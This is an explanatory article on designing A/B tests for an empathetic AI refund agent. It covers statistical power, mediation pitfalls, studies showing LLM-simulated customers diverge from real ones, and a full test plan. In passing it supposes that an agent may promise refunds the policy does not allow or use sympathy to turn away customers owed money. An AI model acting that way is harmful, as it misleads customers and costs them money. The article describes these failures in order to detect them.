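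A team that measures five independent outcomes has about a 23% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level even if the versions are equally good. The team should therefore write down its main outcome and how that outcome will be calculated before it sees any results.

Gelbrich and colleagues note that studies of automated agents mostly measure responses such as trust. For a refund agent, the main outcome should be whether the customer gets the right decision and any money she is owed, but studies should also record her satisfaction.

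The retailer may also want to know why a version works, but a mediation analysis can mislead here. Suppose the empathetic opening raises perceived warmth by 0.8 points and satisfaction by 0.3, but warmth itself has no effect on satisfaction. The opening may instead work by reassuring customers that somebody will deal with the delay. Suppose also that customers in a good mood rate both warmth and satisfaction higher, and that mood accounts for half the variation in warmth ratings within each version.

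If a better mood raises both ratings equally, customers who rate warmth one point higher will rate satisfaction about 0.5 points higher on average. The analysis multiplies 0.8 by 0.5 and reports an indirect effect of 0.4 points through warmth, although the true indirect effect is zero. It also reports a direct effect of −0.1, which wrongly suggests that the opening lowers satisfaction in some other way. Adding more customers would make both estimates more precise but would not correct them.

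A better test is to vary the suspected cause directly. If the opening works through reassurance, a plain sentence such as "I have found your return and nothing is missing" should produce much of the benefit, and adding sympathy to it should help little more. The retailer could test this by randomly including or omitting the reassuring sentence and the sympathetic one, each independently of the other.

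### How many customers

The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. For an average such as a satisfaction score, the number of customers needed in each version is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the smallest standardised difference worth detecting, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For d = 0.1, n is about 1,570. Halving d quadruples the number.

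For a yes-or-no outcome that changes from a share p₁ to a share p₂, the formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a rise in conversion (the share of customers who buy) from 5% to 5.5% requires about 31,000 customers per version, calculated as 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0520) / 0.000025.

| Outcome | Change to detect | Customers per version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, if everyone answers | d = 0.1 | 1,570 |
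| Satisfaction, if 15% answer | d = 0.1 | 10,500 |
| Repeat contact | 38% to 36% | 9,100 |
| Conversion | 5% to 5.5% | 31,000 |

Small studies can therefore say very little about resolution. Brun and colleagues report that emotional sensitivity didn't affect whether users' problems were solved. Their statistics imply that 10 of 14 people had their problem solved by the emotional chatbot and 10 of 16 by the stoic one. The difference is 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −25 to 42. The emotional chatbot could have been much better or much worse at solving problems, and the study would probably have missed it. (The participants were mostly friends and family, and the researchers describe the study as a pilot.)

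### Can simulated customers replace real ones?

Language models can simulate thousands of customers overnight, but several studies from 2026 compared simulated users with people and found errors large enough to change a retailer's decision.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison of real and simulated users for customer service. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer in the 165 tasks of τ-Bench, always with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8%. It did worse with four models trained specially to imitate people than with real people, apparently because those models were bad at following the task.

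Simulated customers make the agent's job easier. They volunteer order numbers and email addresses that people leave out, and they rarely lose their temper. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. This is a serious flaw in a test of empathy, because the agent has little need to show sympathy when customers rarely get angry.

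The errors also vary with the task. In *Lost in Simulation*, GPT-4o served US participants and simulated customers on 18 retail tasks. On tasks where the agent had failed with every simulated customer, it succeeded with people 31% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded with 60% of simulated customers, it succeeded with only 39% of people. Some of this is probably chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by just five simulated runs each, and an agent may fail five times in a row by bad luck. Changing the model that played the customer also changed the success rate on the full set of retail tasks by up to 9 percentage points.

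Simulated customers represented some people worse than others. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). A retailer that tested only on simulated customers could miss that difference.

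Even the people in these two studies were acting out instructions, so they had no reason to give up on a refund or decide against a purchase. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Chen gave a language model the start of a conversation and compared its next message with what the customer had actually written. The model easily imitated customers who eventually bought. Among those who didn't buy, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, and the simulated customers spent nearly twice as much of their time weighing up the offer. Telling the model that it could lose interest didn't fix this, because it then made the wrong customers lose interest.

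Simulators also give higher ratings than people do. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points higher than people did on human-likeness and 0.83 points higher on willingness to use it again, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded. Automatic scoring also differed from human judgment. People judged as successful 70.6% of the conversations that τ-Bench marked as failures. Some of them may have been satisfied with an outcome that was wrong in the database, so human judgment and automatic scoring can't replace each other.

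To compare two versions of its agent, the retailer needs simulated customers to respond to the change between them as people do. A constant error would matter less, because it would cancel out in the comparison. If simulated customers rated both versions one point too high, the difference between the ratings would still be right.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones, using real conversations from general-purpose chatbots. Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after the AI challenged something they had said, compared with 8.2% after it agreed. The main simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its responses depended mostly on whether the AI seemed to be right. After a challenge, it objected 21% of the time if the AI was correct and 49% if it wasn't, compared with 19% and 24% for real users.

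This would distort a test of whether an empathetic refund agent gives in to pressure. When the agent correctly tells a customer that she isn't owed a refund, the simulated customer accepts the answer, while a real one is almost as likely to argue as when the agent is wrong. Some other simulators in Huang's study reacted to being challenged much more like people do, so the retailer would have to check the one it uses.

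Choosing the simulator with the most realistic answers may not improve estimates of an effect. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) compared three older language models with 59,508 people in an experiment on climate messages. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple statistical models trained on human data, but their errors in estimating the messages' effects were twice as large. These errors were largest for behaviour. Showing the models examples from similar people made their individual answers more realistic and their estimates of effects worse in eight of nine cases.

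Studies of simulated commercial tests found that the simulations can overestimate or underestimate real effects. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, simulated 67 past marketing experiments at a large online retailer, and the simulated effects were several times too large. The simulations got the direction right 70% of the time, compared with 57% for always predicting a positive effect. The real results were so noisy that repeating an experiment would have given the same direction only about 69% of the time. Persson (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, found that raw simulations of news headline tests recovered only 39% of the effect on people.

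A retailer can't correct for an error without knowing its direction. Both papers reduced their errors by calibrating the simulations against human data, so a retailer would still need to collect some. Hut and Masoero cut the squared error by a factor of about 77 in 16 of their experiments. But most of the real effects were tiny, so shrinking every prediction towards zero would also have reduced the error a lot. The improvement therefore isn't strong evidence that the calibrated simulation could pick the better version.

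None of these studies varied an agent's empathy, so how simulated customers respond to sympathy is still unknown. Simulated customers are still useful for finding faults, such as an agent promising a refund the policy doesn't allow, provided someone checks that the customer behaved as instructed. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes simulated customers that reveal information too early, invent facts or end the chat too soon, all of which change the agent's task.

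### A full design for the refund agent

The retailer could run the test in this order:

1. Run 2,000 old refund requests through the plain, length-matched and empathetic versions. Staff who don't know which version wrote a reply check its facts and the amount of the refund.
2. Have simulated customers press each version for refunds they aren't owed, and fix any faults.
3. Ask 300 people, 100 per version, to chat with the agent and rate its empathy. This is enough to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, and a smaller one would suggest that customers will barely notice the sympathy.
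4. For eight weeks, randomly assign each customer to a version at her first refund request, and keep her there until the last follow-up. All versions disclose that they are AI, follow the same refund policy and offer a human in the same way.
5. Count every customer assigned, including those who leave the chat or switch to the phone.

The main outcome is whether, within 14 days, the customer has received the right decision and any money due, without having to contact the retailer again about the same refund. A customer who gives up on money she is owed therefore counts as a failure. If 70% of customers get the successful outcome with the plain version, detecting a rise to 72% takes about 8,100 customers per version. The retailer could aim for 9,000 per version, or 27,000 in all, to allow for duplicate accounts and errors in the records.

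A company should first compare the empathetic version with the plain one, since that is the change it is considering. It should test the empathetic version against the length-matched one only if the first difference is significant. Fixing this order in advance keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% without requiring more customers.

| Measure | When | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision, money paid, no repeat contact (main outcome) | 14 days | Refund and contact records |
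| Repeat contact alone | 3 and 14 days | Contact records, including phone and email |
| Satisfaction | After the chat | Survey, with response rates for each version |
| Wrong statements about policy | Every week | Staff check a random sample of chats |
| Money owed but never paid | 90 days | Audit of a random sample of customers |
| Time and money spent chasing the refund | 90 days | Phone survey of a random sample |

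At a 15% response rate, 9,000 customers per version would produce about 1,350 ratings each, enough to detect a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations. For the phone survey, the retailer could call 2,000 customers per version. If half answered, it could detect a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations.

The last two measures cover the customer's later welfare. A customer whose refund arrives three weeks late may have paid an overdraft fee, and one who accepted a wrongful refusal may have lost the whole refund. The retailer should decide beforehand how many wrong statements about policy would make it stop the test early.

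If satisfaction rises and nothing else changes, the retailer can reasonably adopt the empathetic version as a more pleasant way of giving the same service. But it should reject that version if the amount of money owed to customers but never paid also rises, because sympathy may have made customers easier to turn away.
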